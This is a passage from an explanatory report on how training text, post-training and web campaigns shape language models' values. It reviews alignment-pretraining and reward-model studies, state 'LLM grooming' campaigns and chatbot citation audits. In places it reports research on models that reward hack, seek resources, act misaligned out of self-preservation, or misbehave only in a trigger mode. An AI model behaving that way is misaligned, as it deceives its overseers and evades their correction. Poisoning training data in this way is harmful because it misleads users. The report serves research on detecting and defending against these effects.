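These effects were also fairly narrow. Measures of general personality, such as extraversion, hardly differed between the base models, and post-training removed most of the differences in darker traits such as narcissism. Novels rewritten to include a kindly AI companion were much less effective than documents about the test's own scenarios. A thousand authors who portray AI warmly in ordinary fiction may have less influence than the headline figures suggest.

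### Larger models and harder tests

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Alignment Pretraining* pointed out that the researchers hadn't tried giving a model the same documents after post-training, to see whether they work better in pretraining or just as well at any stage. The researchers replied that they were keen to look at this.

The most important follow-up so far is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The researchers made three copies of a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and the third on neither. All three then went through supervised tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers, and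 training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

On the original multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the first study. On seven tests of chat behaviour, the copies trained on good and bad examples differed clearly on only two, and each did better on one of them. Both did at least as well as the copy that had seen neither kind of document. On tests where the model acted as an agent and carried out tasks over several steps, the average scores of the three copies did not differ significantly.

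OpenAI's researchers suspect that reading about misalignment, good or bad, made the subject more salient to the model. Their result is good evidence that these documents don't produce a broad change in character. It tells us less about the effect of ordinary text on AI, which is far more varied and which a model reads throughout pretraining. The experiment also left out safety training, so it can't show whether that training would have preserved or removed the differences.

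Geodesic Research, the group behind the original study, now accepts that alignment pretraining "is not a one-size-fits-all solution" once models go through production post-training. It now inserts documents later in training, in an open model with 120 billion parameters. Young describes one such experiment, which used documents stating that AIs misbehave only in a special mode, and the model learned to behave that way. So text about AI can shape a fairly large model, at least when researchers design the text for that purpose.

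Anthropic's findings are more favourable to the idea. In a 2025 experiment, the company trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. Depending on their content, the documents made models reward hack more or less often, and the change often persisted through post-training. In May 2026, according to the news report *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, Anthropic's researchers concluded that misaligned behaviour in Claude came primarily from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

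They consider this the most likely explanation, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a Claude that never read such text would be. When Anthropic tried to correct the behaviour by training a model on dilemmas resembling its test, the model did better on the test but no better on separate measures of misalignment. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, did improve behaviour in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's experiment used only scenarios in which an AI makes a choice, and OpenAI lists documents about a model's intended principles among the things still to try.

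### A judge with the same leanings

Post-training often uses a second model, called a *reward model*, to judge answers. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to score the preferred answer in each pair higher. They then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. Developers usually build the reward model from an existing language model, which has its own leanings.

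Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading open reward models, all built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary. They then compared the scores of words that psychologists associate with *agency*, such as "success" and "skills", to those of words associated with *communion*, such as "love" and "friends".

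Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than those built on Gemma. For a question about the worst thing, the pattern reversed, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma group averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama group averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. One developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest.

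The researchers found the same split in the word probabilities of the Gemma and Llama models before any post-training. They also trained their own reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of both, using the same preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped closing.

More data helped, but it took about 100,000 preference pairs, in runs that ranged from 13,000 to 106,000, to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. That amount didn't close the gap between either of them and Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's method deliberately preserves more of the original language model.

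A simplified formula shows why this matters. In the ideal case, reinforcement learning with a reward model changes the odds between two answers, A and B, as follows:

odds after = odds before × e^(β × (reward for A − reward for B))

Here β sets how strongly the rewards count. Suppose β is 1 and a base model recommends peat-free compost 55 percent of the time and peat 45 percent. A reward model that scores both answers equally leaves that leaning unchanged. If the reward model is built from the same base model and scores the peat-free answer 0.5 higher, the peat-free share rises to 67 percent. An even split would require the reward model to score the peat answer 0.2 higher.

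A leaning from pretraining can enter the finished chatbot both through the model that developers are correcting and through the model they use to correct it. If both are built from the same base, they may share the leaning, which makes the correction less reliable.

The experiments measured one-word answers on a few dimensions of value, so they don't show how much the resulting chatbots would differ in conversation. Christian and colleagues also didn't trace the split between "love" and "freedom" to any particular text. Llama and Gemma differ in more than their training corpora, so the split is evidence that differences between base models survive later training, but only indirect evidence about how writers can influence models.

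Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They asked models what somebody would say about a friend's disappointing cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to honesty and to kindness. Across eight combinations of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods, the base model seemed to matter more than the feedback or the method. But these "base models" were already instruction-tuned, so some of the lasting differences may come from earlier post-training.

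### What post-training can overwrite

In other experiments, post-training had much more influence on values. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked how four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered 550 questions during post-training, on subjects such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

Supervised tuning, which trains a model on example conversations, changed these stances quickly. When trained on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave neutral answers about immigration 38 percentage points more often, and nearly all of that increase came in the first 9 percent of training. With Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, neutral answers barely increased and supportive ones rose by 15 points. The models were copying the data, since about 72 percent of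 the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. Developers use both collections mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so post-training can add unintended values as well as remove them.

The next stage, training on pairs of better and worse answers, hardly changed the stances. In two widely used datasets, the answers in a pair usually differed in tone or length but took much the same position. Bhatia and colleagues also wrote pairs that took opposite sides. Training on these with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model, raised support for immigration by 53 points. DPO was less successful at establishing a stance that the model had rarely taken before. Reinforcement learning with a reward model still changed almost nothing, probably because it penalises the model for moving far from its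 starting point.

Supervised tuning seems to matter a great deal in commercial models too. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) reports that when the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash received only the supervised stage, their results on a range of safety tests were very close to those of the released products. The paper limits this finding to Gemini, and the finding doesn't separate the contribution of supervised tuning from that of pretraining. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, reports that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the supervised data often failed to remove the trait.

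In October 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues published the most controlled study of the subject, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They trained three base models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on answers to survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, most often disagree. They varied one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10.

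On questions that the training data covered, a majority in the data became a larger majority in the models' answers. The preferences also spread to questions that the data didn't cover, but more weakly. When a model reasoned before answering, its answers stayed close to the proportions in the data.

The researchers then tried to remove the preferences. They prepared eleven versions of a Llama model that sided with Democrats on 0 to 99 percent of the questions where they took a side. Another round of supervised tuning with a roughly balanced mixture brought every version back to an even split. DPO with balanced data left them near where they had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach an even split. For some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture restored the balance.

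This shows that supervised tuning can erase even an extreme preference if the developer knows which questions to cover. However, the preferences came from an earlier round of supervised tuning, and Liu and colleagues did not score the base models. They cite a 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, an early demonstration that political biases in pretraining data can pass into language models and affect the tasks people use them for. That paper can't show how much of such a bias a current chatbot would keep.

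Post-training can also transfer values from one model to another. Liu and colleagues had partisan Llama models answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task collections, including one of school mathematics problems. Smaller models from three families, trained only on such answers, picked up some of the partisan preference. A developer who trains a model on answers from another company's chatbot could import the chatbot's leanings in the same way, and wouldn't find them by reading the mathematics answers.

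### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement may be due to differences in what the post-training data covers. Supervised tuning worked best on the survey questions it included. The safety examples in the study by Tice and colleagues mostly left out deception and power, and the effects of pretraining on those subjects lasted. Anthropic's researchers explain agents' failures the same way. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes them as saying that a model "tends to revert to the pretraining prior" in dilemmas that post-training doesn't cover. This explanation would also fit the pro-government answers that commercial chatbots give in some languages. It would fit a bias about compost too, since few developers are likely to write safety examples about gardening.

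Coverage can also be incomplete within a single subject. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a related problem in models trained first on insecure computer code and then on harmless conversations. More harmless conversations reduced bad behaviour on standard tests, but the behaviour persisted when the prompt set up a coding task. Brazilek and Tidmarsh summarise an Anthropic study in which standard training made a model safe in chat but not when it acted as an agent. Both cases are analogies for what might happen to a value from pretraining, because the bad behaviour came from later training.

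But coverage can't be the whole explanation. Instruction tuning weakened most of the brand preferences in the comment experiments, although its conversations presumably included little about Citroen and Renault. The amount of text may also matter, since the brand passages made up at most 0.1 percent of the training tokens, compared with about 1 percent for most of the documents about AI. A more thoroughly learned association might survive more unrelated training.

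The evidence doesn't show that broad dispositions consistently survive later training while narrow preferences fade. The broad difference between Llama and Gemma in agency and communion lasted. But the documents about AI had their most durable effects on scenarios close to the ones they described, and their effects on personality mostly disappeared. The difference between Llama and Gemma presumably reflects everything that went into the two models, which may be why it is harder to remove than something a small set of documents added.

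The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the comment experiments, tuning removed a larger share of the effect in larger models. But when Christian and colleagues compared instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the preference for "Freedom" or "Love" generally grew with size. OpenAI's model was probably the most capable in any of the controlled experiments here and showed little lasting effect, but its post-training was also different, so size may not have mattered.

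A value can also survive as a susceptibility that ordinary tests miss. Liu and colleagues took models whose preference had changed from Republican to Democratic over three stages of training and trained them a little more on Republican answers. On average, the models switched on 83 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic answer, compared with 28 percent for models that had leaned Democratic from the start. With only two stages, the difference was much smaller, 37 percent against 26. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports a similar effect in an artificial task. When more of the pretraining examples were misaligned, a narrow kind of bad behaviour taught in later training spread about twice as far on the hardest problems, but hardly any further on the easiest.

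Comparing a model before and after post-training can mislead, because measured values depend on the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make the same choices while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The rate at which a model traded one outcome against another, such as lives in different regions, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5 between tasks. A leaning could therefore seem absent from a neutral questionnaire after post-training but still appear when the model writes an essay.

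A cleaner test would add small, one-sided contributions on twenty subjects to a pretraining corpus, cover ten of those subjects in post-training, and then measure the model's leanings on all twenty in several kinds of task. If post-training removes leanings by covering their subjects, they should mostly disappear on the ten covered subjects and remain on the other ten. If any further training weakens them, they should fade on all twenty.

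## Campaigns aimed at chatbots, through training or through search

The editors and novelists whose text shifted models in the earlier studies were writing for people. Governments, marketers and protesters now also publish text that they hope a chatbot or its crawler will pick up. Such text can reach a chatbot through its training data or through a web search. People often conflate these two routes in public discussion.

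### Who is writing for chatbots

The best-known case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that repackage pro-Russian claims in many languages. VIGINUM, a French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the network has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Pulse-Z, citing the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), gives a lower rate for that year, about 6,000 articles a day, and a later peak of 23,000 a day. Based on what the sites publish and how much, researchers suspect the motive is *LLM grooming*, which means publishing slanted or false text in the hope that developers will train on it or that chatbots will find it.

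Most of this text probably never reaches a model's training data. Olmo 3's filters and deduplication kept fewer than 4 in 100 crawled documents. At that rate, about 140,000 of 3.6 million articles would remain, and repackaged stories should be removed more often than average. A developer can also block the sites by name. The TildeOpen team did this for its multilingual model, and believed it was the first to filter training data for Russian state propaganda this way. But if the sites aren't blocked, 140,000 articles could still make up most of the text on an obscure claim.

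Israel's campaigns are easier to document, because American law requires agents of foreign governments to file their contracts. In August 2025, Israel hired Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. In the contract, the firm promises websites that will "deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". By March 2026 it had at least 11 such sites, each with a notice that it was run on Israel's behalf, according to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. Parscale told the newspaper that he was openly correcting false claims. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that most of the sites average only a few hundred human visitors a month.

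The value of the whole contract, which Drop Site News puts at $46.5 million, is a poor measure of the effort aimed at chatbots. A June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, or $31.5 million in total, all for "Digital Advertising", and does not mention chatbots. Responsible Statecraft, an online magazine, reported that at least 80 percent of the content under the original $6 million contract was meant for young people on platforms such as TikTok.

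A second contractor, Piro, created the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, which looks like an American think tank. A small notice on the institute's website says Piro made it for the Israeli Government Advertising Agency. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports, totaling more than 560,000 words, published in nine days. Piro's filings include invoices for $900,000 and $100,000, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*. One of the institute's reports, *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026), is about bias in chatbots.

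Piro's agreement doesn't say that the work is meant to influence AI, and the company's co-founder Daniel Rosenberg says the purpose is to put accurate, sourced facts on the public record. But Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reports that Piro's website offers content "engineered for how LLMs evaluate credibility".

The institute's output of 560,000 words comes to perhaps 750,000 tokens, or one in every eight million tokens in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The smallest dose in the brand experiments was about 80 times larger as a share of the training data. A site this small might still shape what a model learns about a neglected subject, but many other sources cover Gaza.

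Marketers want the same kind of influence for products. They use generative engine optimisation to try to get brands into chatbots' answers, just as they use search engine optimisation for search results. In *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026), Hannah Perry of the British think tank Demos says that marketers create pages specifically for language models and edit existing material on Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. Rosenberg has advertised Piro's services to brands too. Firms that sell this work have a reason to say it succeeds, so their success stories are weak evidence.

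Marketing may be closer to aggregate drift than any of the government campaigns, because it involves many companies acting separately. For example, web pages from rival compost companies would largely cancel out on which compost is best. But all of these companies would prefer that gardeners buy compost rather than make it, so their pages would together push a model toward recommending buying it.

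Some people protest against AI companies by feeding false or meaningless text to crawlers. In January 2025, for example, an anonymous programmer released Nepenthes, software that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Gibberish rarely survives the curation and rewriting of training data. Fluent falsehoods would be harder to filter out, but if protesters each invented their own, they would push a model in different directions.

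### What assistants cited before Latvia's election

The largest of the recent audits comes from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. *LLM grooming, measured* (2026) examined the sources that four AI assistants cited in answers about Latvia's parliamentary election of 3 October 2026. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies put 54 questions to Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search service and Google's AI Overviews in Latvian, Russian and English, over ten weeks before and after the vote, and collected 18,263 answers. The questions covered the voting system, parties, candidates, history, minority rights and security.

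The researchers counted answers that cited at least one source owned or influenced by a hostile state. A 2026 summary by the Estonian blog Propastop, *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda*, also gives the figures for state-owned sources alone.

| Language of the question | Hostile state owns or influences a cited source | Hostile state owns a cited source |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 34.6% | 17.8% |
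| English | 9.8% | 6.6% |
| Latvian | 4.0% | 1.4% |

The most cited source was bb.lv, a Russian-language outlet in Latvia that the researchers judged to follow Kremlin narratives. A narrower definition of hostile sources, which doesn't rely on that judgement, halves the figure for answers in Russian, but the relative gap between the languages grows from about ninefold to thirteenfold. On 52 of the 54 questions, answers in Russian cited hostile sources more often than answers in Latvian.

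Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants retrieve and select sources, not coordinated interference. Hostile citations did not increase before the vote, though a campaign timed for it might have raised them. In Russian, 57.5 percent of Gemini's answers cited a hostile source, compared with 41.4 percent for Claude, 20 percent for AI Overviews and 16.8 percent for OpenAI's service. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, so the supply of Russian pages on the web can't fully explain these differences.

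Shortly before the election, Claude almost completely stopped citing Sputnik Latvia and RIA Novosti, two Russian state outlets. A new filter or search setting could easily cause such an abrupt change.

The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of the hostile citations. Russia's foreign ministry, Sputnik and state foundations, which operate openly, appeared much more often. This finding, from a NATO-accredited body whose job includes studying hostile influence, is a useful correction to the attention the network gets. However, a citation records what an assistant looked up, so the count can show that assistants seldom retrieve the network's pages but not whether a developer trained on them. The study did not fully investigate training data.

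The lack of a rise before the vote is evidence against a last-minute campaign, but a steady influence would produce no rise, and Russia has spent decades building up media for Russian speakers abroad.

The assistants' answers to factual questions that the researchers could check were mostly accurate, even when they cited hostile sources. Claude, for instance, used material from Russia's Central Election Commission to describe Latvia's voting system, although Latvian official sites have the same information. But when asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, the assistants cited hostile sources in as many as 80 percent of answers, and the choice of source could affect the whole framing. Only 5.4 percent of the answers that cited the most frequently used hostile state media identified them as such.

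The researchers also analysed 13,476 answers about Sweden's 2026 election, in five languages. Hostile sources appeared in 20.9 percent of the Russian answers, 0.1 percent of the Swedish ones, and less than 1 percent of those in Arabic and Somali. Asking in a minority language therefore doesn't seem to be the problem in itself. An assistant that prioritises pages in the language of the question will find many more state-linked pages when the question is in Russian.

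### Why audits disagree

Other audits have measured how often chatbots repeat Russian falsehoods, with results ranging from 5 to about 70 percent. In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33 percent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5 percent a few weeks later. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up claims that chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation.

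Demos used 50 claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a purported human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and sanctioned by the EU and the United States. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects chosen because mainstream outlets barely cover them. ISD asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and counted citations, much as the Latvian study did.

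| Audit | Subject of the questions | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | False claims from the Pravda network | Answers repeating them | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 Kremlin claims, some widely debunked and some obscure | Answers supporting them | 5% |
| ISD | The war in Ukraine | Answers citing Russian state-attributed sources | Almost 20% |
| Demos | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | Answers endorsing them or treating them as legitimate | 16.6% |
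| GDI | Subjects with little mainstream coverage | Answers repeating contested or false claims | 70% and 71% |

These rates measure different things, so their average would be meaningless. Even within the Demos study, the 16.6 percent excludes the 30.9 percent of answers that discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions. The remaining 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

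Alyukov and colleagues show most clearly how the choice of prompts affects the count. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, and collected 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked. The answers cited Pravda sites 34 times. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of those citations and the other obscure prompts produced 20. The three broad prompts produced none, compared with about eight if the citations had been spread evenly across all 13 prompts.

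They conclude that the chatbots encountered *data voids*, subjects on which good sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for a named laboratory and finds only a Pravda story may use the story because it has nothing else. In most cases the chatbots expressed doubt. Only four of the 34 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, although about a third of the rest presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports".

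A data void is compatible with a deliberate campaign, however. Someone can create the void by inventing a laboratory and writing the only article about it, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge. A campaign's topic share in a training corpus would also be highest on subjects that nobody else writes about, so a campaign that works only on those subjects should produce citations concentrated on obscure prompts.

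The Latvian results don't fit the data-void account well, because hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Part of the difference is that it is easier to get an assistant to cite a hostile source than to repeat a falsehood. A subject can also be well documented in Latvian and much less so in Russian, but the election commission example suggests that assistants sometimes pass over good sources.

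All these audits used questions that researchers chose, so they don't measure how often ordinary users encounter propaganda. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 60 percent of answers about data voids and 2 percent of other answers. An audit that asked only about data voids would find a rate of 60 percent, and one with half its questions about voids would find 31 percent. If one in a hundred real questions falls into a void, users of the same chatbot would see a rate of 2.6 percent.

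ISD found that questions slanted in Russia's favour were also more likely to bring up state-attributed sources. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) was a Latvian test in which reporters asked five free chatbots four questions that contained Kremlin messages. Gemini did best. A year later it had the highest rate in the election study, so either the product had changed or four questions were too few to rank the chatbots.

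The tested product may also differ from the one people use. OpenAI told Euronews that Demos had tested a since-retired model that was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral similarly distinguished its raw models from its finished assistant. Alyukov and colleagues used the ordinary web versions, which are better for estimating what users see.

### Fast effects and lasting ones

On 20 October 2026, a fake video linked to Russia accused a Texas Senate candidate of misconduct. Within two weeks, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools had repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Training a large model takes longer than that, so the tools almost certainly found the claims by searching.

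Errors from search can disappear just as fast. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, recorded 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial with chatbots. Some chatbots gave correct answers within days, often citing the charity's articles, while others kept giving the wrong answer. An assistant's developer can also drop a source overnight, as may have happened with Claude and Sputnik Latvia.

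A trained effect has no such switch and lasts at least until the next round of training. It also leaves no link for a reader to check. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout says of claims absorbed this way, "You won't be able to fact-check it." A retrieved page still has to get through crawling and curation before it becomes training data, so the column goes too far in suggesting that whatever a chatbot ingests eventually does.

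Training draws on a large share of the text about a subject, whereas a search system gives the chatbot only a handful of pages, so one well-placed page can be enough to influence the answer. Many small influences therefore matter less for search, except where they affect which pages rank highly.

At least one of Israel's contractors says openly that it is targeting search. Scott Stouffer, whose company Market Brew works on Parscale's sites, told Axios that persuading AI systems directly is a "misconception" and that the aim is to make information easier to retrieve (*Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*, 2026). The results so far are mixed. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. The Washington Examiner couldn't get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them either. Calcalist reports that Politico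 found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the Hanover Institute's articles, and adds that this is different from retraining a model.

Drop Site News makes the stronger claim that Parscale's campaign is working, based on an analysis of chatbot queries and training data that disinformation experts reviewed. Responsible Statecraft repeats this as a finding that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. Both assistants can search the web, so an answer that matches one of the sites could have come from search rather than training. Even if the sites are in a training corpus, that wouldn't show that they changed any answers.

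### Testing the same model with search off

An auditor can separate the effects of training and search by asking the same version of a model the same questions with search on and off. The auditor has to score the claims in the answers rather than the citations, because citations disappear when search is off.

Suppose the auditor suspects that a campaign in one language is promoting peat-free compost, and asks the model for a compost recommendation 1,000 times in each condition. The table gives invented figures for how often the model recommends peat-free.

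| Language | Search on | Search off |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the campaign | 40% | 22% |
| Another language | 20% | 20% |
| Gap | 20 points | 2 points |

Here 18 points of the 20-point gap appear only when the model can search, so the developer should look first at how the model selects sources. If the gap had stayed at 20 points with search off, changing the sources would not have removed it.

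A simpler check is to compare the date a campaign began with the date a model's training data ends. The Hanover Institute's site started publishing in August 2026, so if a model's training data ended before then, any influence the site has on its answers must come through search. For an older campaign such as the Pravda network, an auditor could compare models trained before and after it began, although successive models differ in many other ways.

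If a gap remains with search off, the model itself has a leaning, which could come from a campaign, ordinary writing in that language or the developer's post-training. The phrase-completion test from the study of Chinese state news would help narrow down the source.

Training can also affect how a model uses search. A model that already leans one way may word its searches differently or give more weight to pages that agree with it. The auditor would then attribute to search an effect that comes partly from training. To check for this, the auditor can give the model the same set of pages in both languages. Any remaining gap comes from how the model interprets the pages, not from which ones it found.

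Small trained effects would be hard to detect this way. With 1,000 answers per language, chance alone typically produces a difference of nearly 2 points, so the 2-point gap in the example could be due to chance. With 10,000 answers per language, the typical chance difference falls to about 0.6 points, and a 2-point gap would be much harder to attribute to chance. Asking one question 10,000 times still doesn't show how the model answers related questions, so an auditor looking for a broader shift would do better to collect the answers from many related questions.

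## How developers could detect a cumulative shift

A filter scores one document at a time, so it cannot detect a cumulative shift, which is a property of the whole collection. Suppose one crawl contains 1,000 documents about compost for tomatoes, 500 of them in favour of peat-free compost, and the next crawl contains another 1,000, with 600 in favour. If every document is accurate and useful, a filter could restore the old balance only by rejecting good documents.

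*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that public curation pipelines keep documents because of their format and don't check whether the content is correct. When Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with planted ones, 5.5 percent of the pages passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent with the original comments, a difference they did not consider significant. Even a filter that checked every fact would accept a thousand true posts that all favor the same view. To find a shift, a developer has to measure the whole corpus and the whole model and compare each with an earlier version.

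### Counting what changed between crawls

The basic record of the corpus is a table showing, for each crawl, what share of the text covers each subject, is in each language, comes from each source, and takes each side of an issue. Developers such as the Olmo team already sort documents by topic, and web addresses identify many sources. Stance is harder to record because somebody has to decide what counts as favouring a claim, and a language model then has to label millions of documents.

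The labels will contain errors, which can look like drift. Suppose a labelling model recognises 90 percent of the documents that favour peat-free compost and wrongly counts 10 percent of the others. If the true share in favour is 55 percent, the measured share is 0.90 × 55 + 0.10 × 45 = 54 percent. A developer who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true share = (measured share − 10) / (0.90 − 0.10)

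But if writing styles change and the labelling model starts to miscount 14 percent of the others, the measured share rises to 55.8 percent. The same correction then gives about 57 percent, even though opinions about compost have not changed.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, dealt with the same problem when they estimated the share of web pages with text that AI wrote or edited. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives. Hardly any such text existed before 2022, so nearly every page their detectors flagged in the early archives was a false positive, which helped them estimate the detectors' error rates. They let these rates vary with language, type of site and text length. After these corrections, the share of pages with AI text reached about 24 percent in August 2026. It was 27.5 percent among the least connected sites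 and 11.6 percent among the most connected.

They also recalculated the gap between those groups as if both had the same mix of languages, site types and lengths, and the gap barely changed. A record of stance needs the same check. The share in favour of peat-free compost could rise because online shops make up more of the crawl, even if neither shops nor gardeners have changed what they say.

Developers also have to decide whether to count a document again when it appears in a later crawl. Li and colleagues built their state media dataset from corpora that remove duplicates only within each crawl. It holds 118 million articles, but only 58 million after removing duplicates across crawls. A developer should keep both counts, because the smaller one better describes what the outlets published and the larger one describes what a model would read if it trained on all the crawls.

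Developers can compare snapshots of the same page to tell whether existing text has changed or different pages have arrived. This works well for Wikipedia, where most pages persist, but much of the web turns over quickly. *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) compared two crawls of South Slavic websites, two years apart, by searching for near-duplicate texts. On average, 82 percent of the texts in the second crawl were new.

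The table splits an invented shift in the same way. Both crawls contain 1,000 documents about compost, and 180 pages appear in both.

| Part of the crawl | Documents | In favour before | In favour after | Effect on overall share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in both crawls | 180 | 90 | 108 | +1.8 points |
| Pages that left, and their replacements | 820 | 410 | 442 | +3.2 points |
| All pages | 1,000 | 500 | 550 | +5.0 points |

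Turnover accounts for most of the change, but support rose by 10 points among the surviving pages and only 4 among the rest. Somebody may be editing old pages, so the developer should look at what the 18 changed pages added. The developer should also split the second row into pages that left and pages that arrived, because a monitor that examined only new text would miss a shift like the one after independent broadcasters blocked crawlers.

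The record needs separate columns for comments, because an article and the comments below it can take opposite sides, and a single label for the whole page would hide that. The developer can extract each page with and without its comments and compare the two.

Finally, a developer can search for near-copies of text from known campaigns, as Waight and colleagues did by counting shared five-word sequences. Such searches find copied text more reliably than paraphrased text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming the variables in a longer code snippet often prevented a tool based on exact matches from ranking the true source first, because each new name broke up the matching passage. A developer who rewrites web pages before training should therefore search the original pages.

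With 10,000 documents about compost in each crawl, chance typically moves the difference in shares by only about 0.7 percentage points, so developers can measure fairly small shifts on well-covered subjects. The variation is larger in practice because syndicated articles are not independent. Developers can also make these counts before training, when the data is easiest to correct. But they can't tell from the counts whether the model's answers will change, since style, repetition and post-training all affect what a model learns.

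### A fixed panel of questions

A developer can track shifts in the model by putting a fixed set of questions about beliefs and values to every saved checkpoint (an intermediate version from training) and every release. The questions about beliefs pair competing claims. Those about values need to cover many subjects and several kinds of task, because a leaning may appear in an essay but not in a questionnaire. The developer should also keep some questions private, since published ones can end up in training data.

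The developer should run the panel with web search off. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) reports a study in which chatbots rated the same items repeatedly in the weeks before the US midterm elections. Every chatbot's ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. After 25 days, several models' ratings differed from their earlier ones by 0.46 to 0.62 points. For comparison, those models' ratings differed from other models' by 0.67 to 0.88 points on a single day. Possible causes of the changes over time include model updates and news found through web search. An outsider can't easily separate these causes, but a developer can hold the model fixed and turn search off.

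Kaplan (2026) shows how to build such a panel in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Each of his main batteries had 30 questions on one tendency, such as whether a model seeks more resources than its task needs, with six paraphrases of each question. He first compared two separate sets of answers from each model. Because the true difference was zero, the measured differences showed how much noise to expect. On one battery, the 95 percent confidence intervals wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

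He then fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful. The table shows how the rate of acceptable answers to the resource-seeking questions changed for one model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
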